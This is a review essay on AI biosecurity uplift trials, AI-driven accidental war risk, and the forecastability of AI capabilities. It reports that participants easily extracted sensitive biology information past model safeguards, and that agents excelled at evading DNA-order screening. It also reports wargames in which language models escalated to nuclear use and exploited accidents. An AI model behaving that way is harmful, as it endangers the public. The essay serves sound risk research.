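Early experiments found little evidence that AI helps people plan biological attacks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes an OpenAI test of 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement over the internet in planning a biological threat, too small to distinguish from chance. The research organisation RAND asked teams to plan attacks and found no significant difference between plans made with and without a language model. Both studies used models that are now very old.

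By February 2026, results on computer-based tasks were quite different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems, either with several leading AI models from 2025 or with the internet alone. Ten participants with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered the written questions over two months, alternating between the two conditions so that each person's results with and without AI could be compared. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, typically did one long task each under a single condition. The most complex tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

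Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. They also outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four task sets with expert scores. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from them.

The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help. Hindustan Times reported that assisted novices scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about half of what the latest models scored alone. So the participants were sometimes ignoring or spoiling good answers, and better-trained users, or models that need less steering, could close the gap without any new scientific ability.

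The study has weaknesses. Participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. A few found some of the public questions posted online, although Zhang and colleagues stopped using one question set early for that reason. Some participants had experience testing language models, which a typical novice lacks. "Four times as accurate" can also still mean getting most answers wrong if accuracy without AI was low. More basically, the study took place entirely on a screen, so participants could give correct answers without being able to carry them out.

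Recent AI agents do this kind of computer work well on their own. On the three tasks in ABC-Bench, which include designing DNA and evading the screening of DNA orders, every agent that Liu and colleagues tested outperformed the median human expert. The agents did best on tasks with plenty of published material and worse on one that required new reasoning. These results matter for the acquisition stage, where screening is supposed to stop a customer who has no other source. They suggest that screening companies should expect people trying to evade them to have competent AI help.

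### Experiments at the bench

Far fewer researchers have put novices in a real laboratory. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no laboratory experience. The participants had three days to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein related to insulin. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five could use only the internet.

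On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, against one of the five without. With so few people, this gap means very little. If four of the ten would have finished with or without AI, at least three of those four would be in the AI group about one time in four by chance. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the pilot did not show what novices can do without expert help. After a second attempt, one more person in each group had succeeded, which makes four with AI and two without, although the paper reports three without.

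Romero-Severson and colleagues put more weight on their observations than on the count. In an early version of the exercise, volunteers used a form of ChatGPT that could process images and speech, and it kept telling them to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The later model didn't do this, but its answers were so long that they slowed people down. Both problems would be hard to find with a multiple-choice test.

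The best evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block some dangerous biology questions. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

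The main endpoint, registered in advance, was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This null result doesn't prove that AI made no difference, because the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that so few people finished all three tasks that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

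Almost everyone had expected more people to finish, with or without AI.

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and practised forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The tasks were harder than expected, so the trial was too small for its purpose. Hong and colleagues calculate that, given the internet group's actual success rate, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

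Other measures in the trial slightly favoured the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. When the team divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

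Hong and colleagues also used a statistical model to combine results from all five tasks they had set, the three core ones and two others. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have had no effect. (The previous interval also ends at 2.62, by coincidence.) They chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, which is a reason to trust it less than the main endpoint. Still, it makes a very large average effect from mid-2025 models unlikely. If a 1.42-fold gain applied independently to each of five stages, it would multiply the chance of completing the chain by nearly six. The gain doesn't seem to have compounded in the trial, where the estimated improvement on the three core tasks together, from the same statistical model, was 1.32-fold.

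The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants did not have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory, join the tasks into one continuous project or hide what they were doing. But a real attacker might have years rather than eight weeks, and might care more about the outcome than a student paid by the hour. Five participants completed the core tasks without AI, so the laboratory skills involved aren't quite as rare as some doubters suggest.

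### Bad hands or bad advice

AI helped novices a lot on a computer but little at the bench. Better language models won't change that much if the obstacle is physical skill, but the next generation could change it a lot if the problem was bad advice from the models.

Some of the trial's results support the first explanation. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show things that are difficult to describe in text, such as what a healthy dish of cells looks like or how steadily to hold a tool. Over the eight weeks, participants who had AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those who didn't have it became more convinced that it would have helped. Heavier AI users did no better at growing cells than lighter ones.

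A report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, covered in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, found that AI also helps professional scientists less in the laboratory, though they use it a great deal. Scientists can usually recognise bad advice, so a novice's inability to do so is probably not the only reason AI helps less there.

However, Hong and colleagues also found that the models often gave wrong answers about the DNA task. One of them, Joe Torres, said the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) investigated this in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND published in November. They read the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 77 people in the AI group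 as having requested the right materials for the DNA task. Only 12 of the 77 completed it, so it looked as though most people knew what to do but couldn't do it.

The notebooks show, however, that many of the 56 had requested the right materials along with wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29 people were using an approach that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, about twice the 21% success rate for all 56. So a large share of the group failed at a purely analytical step, before manual skill came into it.

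This is a real correction, though 41% probably overstates novices' ability. The 29 who had the right approach may have been more careful than the other participants, who would then have done worse in the lab even with perfect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know how the others would have done. They also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better. That is good evidence that the advice has improved, but not that novices can now carry it out, which most of the 29 failed to do even with the right approach.

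Both explanations are partly right. Mid-2025 models misled many novices, and the physical work stopped many who were on the right track. Better models can fix the first problem much faster than the second.

### Who ranks this danger first

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in July 2026 that when its journalists privately asked AI leaders which risk they feared most, almost all named a killer pathogen, though Axios called the scenario plausible rather than likely. A month earlier, Altman, Amodei and the heads of AI at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta had signed an open letter warning of AI-derived bioweapons.

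But the attacker in the scenario that Axios describes is a state-backed group or a well-resourced individual, rather than a novice, who uses AI to make a known pathogen more dangerous. Such attackers can hire trained scientists, so the novice trials provide little evidence about them. People often contrast reports of what AI leaders fear with trials of what students can do in eight weeks, as if both concerned the same danger. The leaders could be right about well-resourced attackers even if the doubters are right about novices.

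People with some training fall between novices and state programmes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. This is plausible and, if true, would undermine any policy that relies on novices being incompetent, but the evidence is thin. Half of the participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues were studying biological sciences, and the team found no sign that experience changed how much AI helped. But they could check this only for growing cells, and they had excluded anyone with substantial laboratory experience.

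Olvera, one of the doubters, accepts that AI can help an attacker a lot with research and planning, but points out that the virus in the trial was simpler than influenza and that releasing a weapon presents further engineering problems. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan quoted in the Hindustan Times article, also stresses how hard it is to put theory into practice. These are good reasons to expect most novices to fail, but weaker reasons to expect all of them to fail, which is what matters if a single success could start an epidemic.

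The other side has shown that AI removes much of the intellectual difficulty, but it often assumes that this is most of the difficulty. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that getting all the information in one answer is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing. He is right about planning, and Zhang's results support him. For laboratory work, the best available estimate is still that AI gives a modest benefit, which might be zero, and that estimate comes from tests of models more than a year old.

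### Which result would settle it

The newest trial provides little evidence on this question. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the AI developer Reflection, described a small exercise in which novices used either the company's Beam model or Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Graders scored the plans against 14 indicators, and Beam gave less help than Kimi K3. The exercise involved no laboratory work, so it could not measure practical skill or whether the plans would succeed. Comparing Beam with a rival model also reveals little about how much either one helps beyond what novices could find on the internet, and is open to the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warned about. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. No results seem to have been published yet from a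 laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

By the standard formula, such a trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as in the 2025 trial, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate. Giving participants more time might be cheaper than recruiting more of them, because a higher success rate in both groups would make differences easier to detect.

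It would also help to add a third group, given correct written instructions from experts instead of AI, to show how far perfect advice can take a novice. If most of the group failed while working with a harmless virus, physical skill would be the main obstacle, and better chatbots would make little difference until robots or video guidance improved. If most succeeded, the obstacle would be the advice, and uplift should grow as models become more accurate. Either result would be more informative than another comparison of AI with the internet alone, because it would apply to future models as well as the ones tested.

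The doubters should change their minds if accurate 2026 models raised the AI group's completion rate from about 6% to something like 40%, especially if those who succeeded were ordinary novices rather than a talented few. The worried side should become much less worried about novices if a trial large enough to detect a doubling found no difference even though the models' advice was correct. An intermediate result, say 6% against 12%, would change neither side's view much. The effect would be real, but its importance would depend on how many people try, which no laboratory can measure.

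Laboratory trials are also slow compared with AI development. The 2025 trial ended in August, and by the time its results came out the following February, the models it had tested were out of date. Developers that wait for laboratory evidence before adding safeguards will always be relying on evidence about an earlier model.

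## Could automated systems start a war by accident?

Unlike a bioweapon attack, a war can start without anyone wanting one. Unintended escalation occurs when a conflict becomes more violent without any leader choosing that result. AI could contribute if opposing weapons react to each other before anyone can stop them, if a false warning reaches leaders who have only minutes to decide, or if a commander accepts bad advice from a machine.

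Most such accidents would fall far short of a catastrophe. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) counted an event as a catastrophe only if it killed at least a million people across several regions. They doubted that autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input, could do this in the near term, given the weapons' cost and the limits on how many can be produced. They saw much more danger in the interaction between AI and nuclear weapons. RAND's *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?* (2018) warned that AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never controlled the weapons.

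### Machines that answer machines

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several percent within minutes, then recovered most of the loss in less than an hour. No program had to malfunction to cause this. A large automated sell order had reached the market when investors were already nervous, and other firms' trading programs reacted to the falling prices and to one another.

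*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), by the former Army Ranger and Pentagon official Paul Scharre, describes the dangers of fielding weapons that act on their own. Scharre has used the flash crash to explain one of these dangers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he asked whether there could be a "flash war", in which machines interact so fast that fighting escalates in ways people struggle to control.

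A simple model with invented numbers shows what this would take. Suppose two countries' drones patrol the same strait, and each side's software answers any hostile act with one that is 10% stronger. After 60 replies, the response is about 300 times as strong as the first act. At one reply per second, this takes a minute. If an officer spent five minutes approving each reply, it would take five hours, and someone would presumably call the other side before then. Now suppose one side's replies are instead 20% weaker than the acts that provoked them. Each pair of replies then multiplies the strength by 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, so the exchange dies out. Whether an incident grows therefore depends on both programs together, and because each country keeps its program secret, neither can test the combination in advance.

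The comparison with markets is imperfect. A sell order takes effect in a fraction of a second, but a ship needs hours to reach a new position, and a drone that has fired its missiles has to go back for more. These delays give people time to intervene. A flash war is more plausible between forces already within range of each other, or in cyberspace, where attacks don't require moving ships or aircraft.

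Markets are safer than battlefields in other ways. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped to end the 2010 crash, and the exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, but a missile strike can't be cancelled afterwards. Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields also lack the markets' circuit breakers. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law has proposed a military version, which would automatically narrow what AI systems may do once the fighting passes a set intensity. But an exchange can halt every trader at once, while a military can restrain only its own systems. An enemy who learned the threshold could also push the fighting past it on purpose. The proposal would work much better if rivals agreed to adopt it together.

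Competition makes such restraint hard. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre for 80,000 Hours, recalls that Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how America should respond if its competitors' machines made worse decisions but made them faster. People could also lose control of the pace of fighting without making any weapon fully autonomous. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, wrote a fictional history in which US and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange after a flash war, although neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons. The story is not evidence, and no real war is known to have started this way, but it points to a weakness in any rule that covers only autonomous weapons, because software that merely informs people can also speed up their decisions.

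### The alarms of 1979 and 1983

Warning systems have given false alarms before. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft took off. Officers then checked the data directly from the satellites and radars, found no missiles, and concluded within minutes that the alarm was false. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system.

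On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he didn't trust the new system. Ground radar never confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flare of rocket engines.

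Both times, somebody checked the alarm against information from a different source. The NORAD officers had the raw sensor data, and Petrov had his knowledge of how a nuclear war would probably begin. AI could weaken this protection by combining the sources before a person sees them. An officer who receives one fluent summary of satellite, radar and intelligence reports can't easily notice when the radar and satellite data conflict. According to *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), which cites the American use of language models in the war on Iran, companies are already building, testing or selling AI agents that combine data in this way.

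Rodriguez asks whether an AI system would have been wise enough to make the same judgement as Petrov. It might have been, if its training had covered his reasoning that a real first strike would involve many more than five missiles. A person has the advantage of being able to make that judgement even if nobody foresaw the particular malfunction.

The historical record is weak evidence that people reliably catch false alarms, because if they had failed, far fewer people would be alive to study it. The record also includes few serious alarms. Even if officers had caught ten out of ten, that would be statistically compatible with a miss rate as high as one in four.

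### One contraband ship in 10,000

Petrov was right to doubt the alarm because even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when what it looks for is rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10,000 ships pass through a strait and one of them carries contraband. A detector is right 99% of the time, both for ships with contraband and for ships without it. It will almost certainly flag the ship with contraband, but it will also flag 1% of the other 9,999, or about 100 ships. A flagged ship therefore has only about a 1% chance of carrying contraband. A detector that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time, so high accuracy alone does not make a detector useful.

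| Situation | Guilty ships flagged | Innocent ships flagged | Chance that a flagged ship is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ship in 10,000 is guilty, one detector | about 1 | about 100 | 1% |
| The same, with a second independent detector checking every flagged ship | about 1 | about 1 | 50% |
| The same, with a third independent detector | about 1 | about 0.01 | 99% |
| 100 ships in 10,000 are guilty, one detector | 99 | 99 | 50% |

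A second check is very valuable here, but only if it is independent of the first. If the second detector is an analyst who reads the first detector's report and agrees with it, the chance stays at 1%.

The last row shows why false alarms are more dangerous in a crisis. Nobody has ever launched a surprise nuclear attack on a nuclear power, so on an ordinary day an alarm is almost certainly false. When two countries are close to war, an attack is more likely, so leaders have good reason to take the same alarm more seriously. They may also have less time to check it.

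An officer who investigated every flag from this detector would soon learn to distrust it, because 99 out of 100 would be wrong. A general-purpose language model, by contrast, may answer hundreds of routine questions correctly and then get a rare, important one wrong after its users have stopped checking.

### Trusting the machine too much, or too little

That last problem is usually called automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. The standard military example is the Patriot air defence system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq (discussed in Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, 2019). The operators had the final decision to fire, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question" among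 Patriot crews.

Distrusting automated systems can also be deadly. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead. Officers therefore need to know when to be sceptical of machines, and this gets harder as the machines improve. The paper cites earlier research in which people made more errors of automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

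Kahn and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments on people in the military. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify a target. Each cadet then got advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries, and they trusted the algorithm more appropriately overall.

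This is only modestly encouraging. The cadets were less biased than the public, but they may still have been biased, and the researchers can't show that military training made the difference. The cadets were also filling in a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, with no lives at stake. Real operators may have fewer colleagues to correct them. Kahn and colleagues report that American units using the Maven Smart System, an AI targeting tool, needed about 20 people to match the performance of a cell that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That is far more efficient, but it leaves far fewer people who might notice an error.

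### Language models in simulated crises

Automation bias can start a war only if the machine gives bad advice that makes war more likely. Researchers can't create a real crisis to see what an AI adviser would recommend, so they use wargames.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated a world of eight invented nations, all run by the same language model. On each of 14 simulated days, a nation could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The team tested five models in three starting situations, ten times each, for a total of 150 simulations. They scored every action as 2^x − 4, where x runs from 1 for de-escalation to 6 for nuclear use. De-escalation therefore scored −2, a violent conventional attack 28 and a nuclear strike 60.

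All five models escalated at the start, even when no conflict was under way, and none significantly de-escalated over the two weeks. In the neutral situation, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10 to 26. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used nuclear weapons in roughly 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear strikes about 7% of the time, and once output the justification "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues had given the nations conflicting goals and called the work a proof of concept. All of these models are now very old.

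*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) added a comparison with human experts. In 48 teams, 214 national security experts played through a standoff between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Halfway through, an AI-enabled weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties, which makes this the closest of the wargames to an accidental war. Three OpenAI models then simulated teams playing the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for 10 actions and GPT-4o for 9, so the newer models resembled the experts less.

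Expert teams that had tried to calm the situation in the first half still acted aggressively after the misfire 65% of the time. The figure was 73% for GPT-4 and about 85% for the other two models, though the margins of error overlap. Surprisingly, describing the whole team to the models as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. Before the misfire, the experts also recommended rules for using the weapon, and, worryingly, telling them whether it was more or less accurate had no detectable effect on those rules. With only 48 teams, the game could have missed a modest effect, but one would hope that experts care a great deal about accuracy.

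In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 play the leaders of two nuclear powers against each other in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose an action that could differ from it. The options ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning the use of smaller nuclear weapons on the battlefield.

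| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use or higher | Reached a threat of strategic nuclear attack or higher | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time.

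Payne also built accidents into the game. Each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe than the model had chosen, and only the side responsible knew that this was unintended. Accidents happened in 86% of the games. They caused both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars; the model had chosen something less extreme each time. Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war once. The models sometimes tried to exploit an accident, whereas a frightened government would ideally rush to explain it. After one of its own accidents, GPT-5.2 reasoned that the opponent might see it as unpredictable, and that this gave it an opening.

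However, the 95% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The game gave territory to whichever side acted more forcefully, in proportion to the difference in force, and a side that gained enough territory won outright, so a player who wanted to win had good reason to escalate. The count also appears to include every action above the tactical level, some of which were threats rather than attacks. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish precise rates.

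His finding about deadlines is probably more useful. In games with no fixed end, GPT-5.2 seldom used nuclear weapons and lost every game against another model. When the scenario set a deadline, it reached at least tactical nuclear use in every game and won 75% of them. Someone who had tested it only in open-ended games would have thought it too cautious. The scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways too, so the deadline may not explain all of the change, but anyone testing a model as a military adviser should include time pressure.

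### How far the games can be trusted

A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found lower rates. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In the 76 crisis scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8% and 23% of the time, depending on the model, and most of these choices were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

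These results are more compatible with Payne's than they seem, because they measure nuclear use per answer, while Payne's measure it per crisis. An average game in Payne's tournament involved about 31 decisions. If a model used nuclear weapons in 1.9% of independent decisions, about 45% of 31-decision games would include nuclear use. This is only an illustration, since real decisions in a crisis depend on each other, but it shows that an adviser can seem safe when tested on single questions and still be unsafe over a long confrontation.

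The models' answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in a different order, and a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the crisis questions. A commander who asked once couldn't tell from the answer that the next one might be different. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that nobody currently has a way to verify that an advanced model won't make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

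Simulations are good for finding such weaknesses and comparing models, but they are a poor guide to how often a real government would go to war, because the models had no cities to lose and no advisers urging delay. Some of the bias may come from computerised wargaming rather than from language models. Rivera and colleagues and Lamparth and colleagues both cite historical research showing that, long before today's language models, heavily computerised wargames produced more nuclear use than games between people.

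None of these four studies had a person make the decision after hearing the model's advice, which is the biggest gap. The wargames show what models recommend, and the West Point experiment shows how cadets treat advice about a target. We can't simply combine these results, because an officer who would accept a machine's identification of a tank might reject its suggestion of a nuclear strike. I worry more about less dramatic advice. A model that consistently describes ambiguous manoeuvres as hostile could make escalation seem normal without ever recommending it.

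### Promises of human control

Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, as having said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. President Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed this principle in November 2024. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot.

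These rules make it less likely that a machine will launch a nuclear weapon by itself, which few people expect anyway. They do much less to prevent a person from launching one because of a machine's mistake. The Patriot crews of 2003 had the control that the rules require. A non-binding declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, addresses this risk more directly. According to Kahn and colleagues, it urges states to train personnel to understand what their systems can't do and to reduce the risk of automation bias.

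RAND's 2025 report on AI covers the risk of human extinction, not the risk of accidental war, so it is less reassuring here than it may look. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, the researchers found nuclear war an unlikely route to extinction, but a war that killed hundreds of millions of people and left billions alive would be consistent with that finding. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that, in RAND's view, AI could still cause considerable devastation if people programmed it to and gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. A RAND scientist, writing in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, also called pandemics and nuclear war more tangible concerns than AI doom.

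A better argument for the safeguards is that a false alarm has to get past several of them. Either different sensors have to agree or officers have to overlook the disagreement, and then a leader has to decide that waiting is worse than firing. Countries with missile submarines can usually wait, because the submarines would survive a first strike and could retaliate later. This is a strong reason to think a single error is unlikely to cause a nuclear war. The argument is weaker for countries whose forces might not survive a first strike, and for conventional clashes, such as the boarding of a ship, that leaders escalate one step at a time.

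### Whether better information prevents wars

AI might also make accidental war less likely. Better software could have recognised that the 1979 alarm came from exercise data and the 1983 alarm from sunlight, and the crew of the Vincennes would have done better to rely on their computer's data. If AI can check an alarm in one minute instead of five, leaders gain four minutes to think. Lamparth and colleagues, who advise caution about using language models for military decisions, accept that cheap simulated wargames could help governments test many more ways to avoid inadvertent escalation.

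These benefits depend on whether militaries use the time saved by faster analysis to check again or to strike sooner. Accurate information can also be dangerous. If AI helped one country find another's submarines and mobile missiles, the second country could no longer rely on being able to retaliate after an attack, so it would have more reason to fire on warning. False alarms would then be more dangerous, even if they became rarer.

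### Testing the whole chain

Much of this disagreement is about facts that militaries could collect. If a defence ministry ran the exercise with invented reports, it would learn most by including a comparison group. Officers would work under time pressure, some with an AI summary and others with a human analyst's summary of the same material. The organisers would plant false reports in the material for both groups. If officers caught 90% of the errors with human summaries and 80% with AI summaries, about 200 planted errors in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. A third group could receive the AI summary and the raw reports, to test whether independent sources restore the protection that worked in 1979.

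There would be less reason to fear automation bias if experienced officers caught as many errors with AI as without it, even after the system had been right a hundred times in a row. If they formally approved most of the false reports, that would be a reason to trust human control less. Military records would also help. Armed forces presumably know how often their AI systems have raised false alarms, who caught them and how late, but almost none of that information is public.

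Flash war is harder to test because rival countries won't share their software. Allies could run their systems against each other, or a laboratory could do the same with products from different manufacturers, and measure whether small incidents grow or die out. If they nearly always died out, even when one side misread the other, the flash crash would start to look like a poor analogy. If they often grew, militaries would have a strong reason to slow their systems down before using them against a real opponent.

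## How well experts forecast AI capabilities and the harm they do

People who forecast the danger from AI may be predicting different things. If the concern is a novice making a pathogen, one forecaster might predict a model's score on a virology test, another whether untrained people can do the laboratory work with the model's help, and another whether anyone will cause an epidemic. Forecasters have mostly expected test scores to rise more slowly than they did, but in the one large trial of laboratory skill they expected too much. Their forecasts of harm have hardly any track record because the events are so rare.

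### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

Developers can predict a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, very well. It falls along a smooth curve as they add computing power, training data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) pointed out that this regularity is a poor guide to any particular skill. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion version got 8% right and the 175-billion version 80%. The paper compares this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than any single day.

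Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and collected dozens of examples. In one, OpenAI's researchers misjudged why GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. They suspected the model's design or its training, and suggested trying a different kind of model. Google's later model PaLM, which had the same general design but was trained with about eight times as much computation, beat chance.

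*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and only a fully correct answer counts. If the model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of a perfect five-digit answer |
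|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 98% | 90% |

The model's accuracy on single digits improves steadily, but its score on whole answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. A short test exaggerates the effect, because with only 20 questions, a model whose true success rate is 3% will score zero about half the time. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the GPT-3 family more questions, even the smallest models beat chance, and when they gave partial credit, the jumps became gradual improvements. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

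In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Alex Tamkin of Anthropic objected that some jumps remain even when researchers use continuous measures. Wei argued that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) adds a reason to distrust the Brier score, one of the smoother measures. A model can improve its Brier score on multiple-choice questions just by learning how often each option is correct, without learning to connect any question with its answer. For forecasting, the best objection came from Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, who noted that Schaeffer and colleagues had not explained how to predict which measures would show a jump, or when, so the abilities were "still unpredictable".

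Both ways of marking are useful for a dangerous ability. Most of a pathogen is no use to an attacker, so all-or-nothing marking is closer to the threat. But partial credit gives better warning, because it can rise while complete success still looks impossible. A developer that tests each step separately may see a dangerous ability coming, provided it has thought to test for that ability. Ganguli and colleagues doubted that developers could think of every ability to test for. A language model accepts any input, so a whole area of competence can stay hidden until somebody happens to ask about it. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found that the right prompts could get it to discuss any topic.

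Even a skill that developers do test may not improve smoothly. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks and found that only 18 of them, or 39%, improved predictably as the models' loss fell. On the rest, performance jumped, got worse, rose and fell, or followed no clear trend. Some experiments on the same task produced different patterns, and their setups differed in details as small as the number of answer options. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes a similar split in the research since then: scores often follow simple curves under controlled conditions and often depart from them in realistic ones. One reason is that further training after the initial stage brings out very different abilities in models that used similar amounts of computing. So the contrast that Ganguli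 and colleagues drew in 2022 has held up fairly well, whether or not one accepts the term "emergent".

### Test scores beat the forecasts

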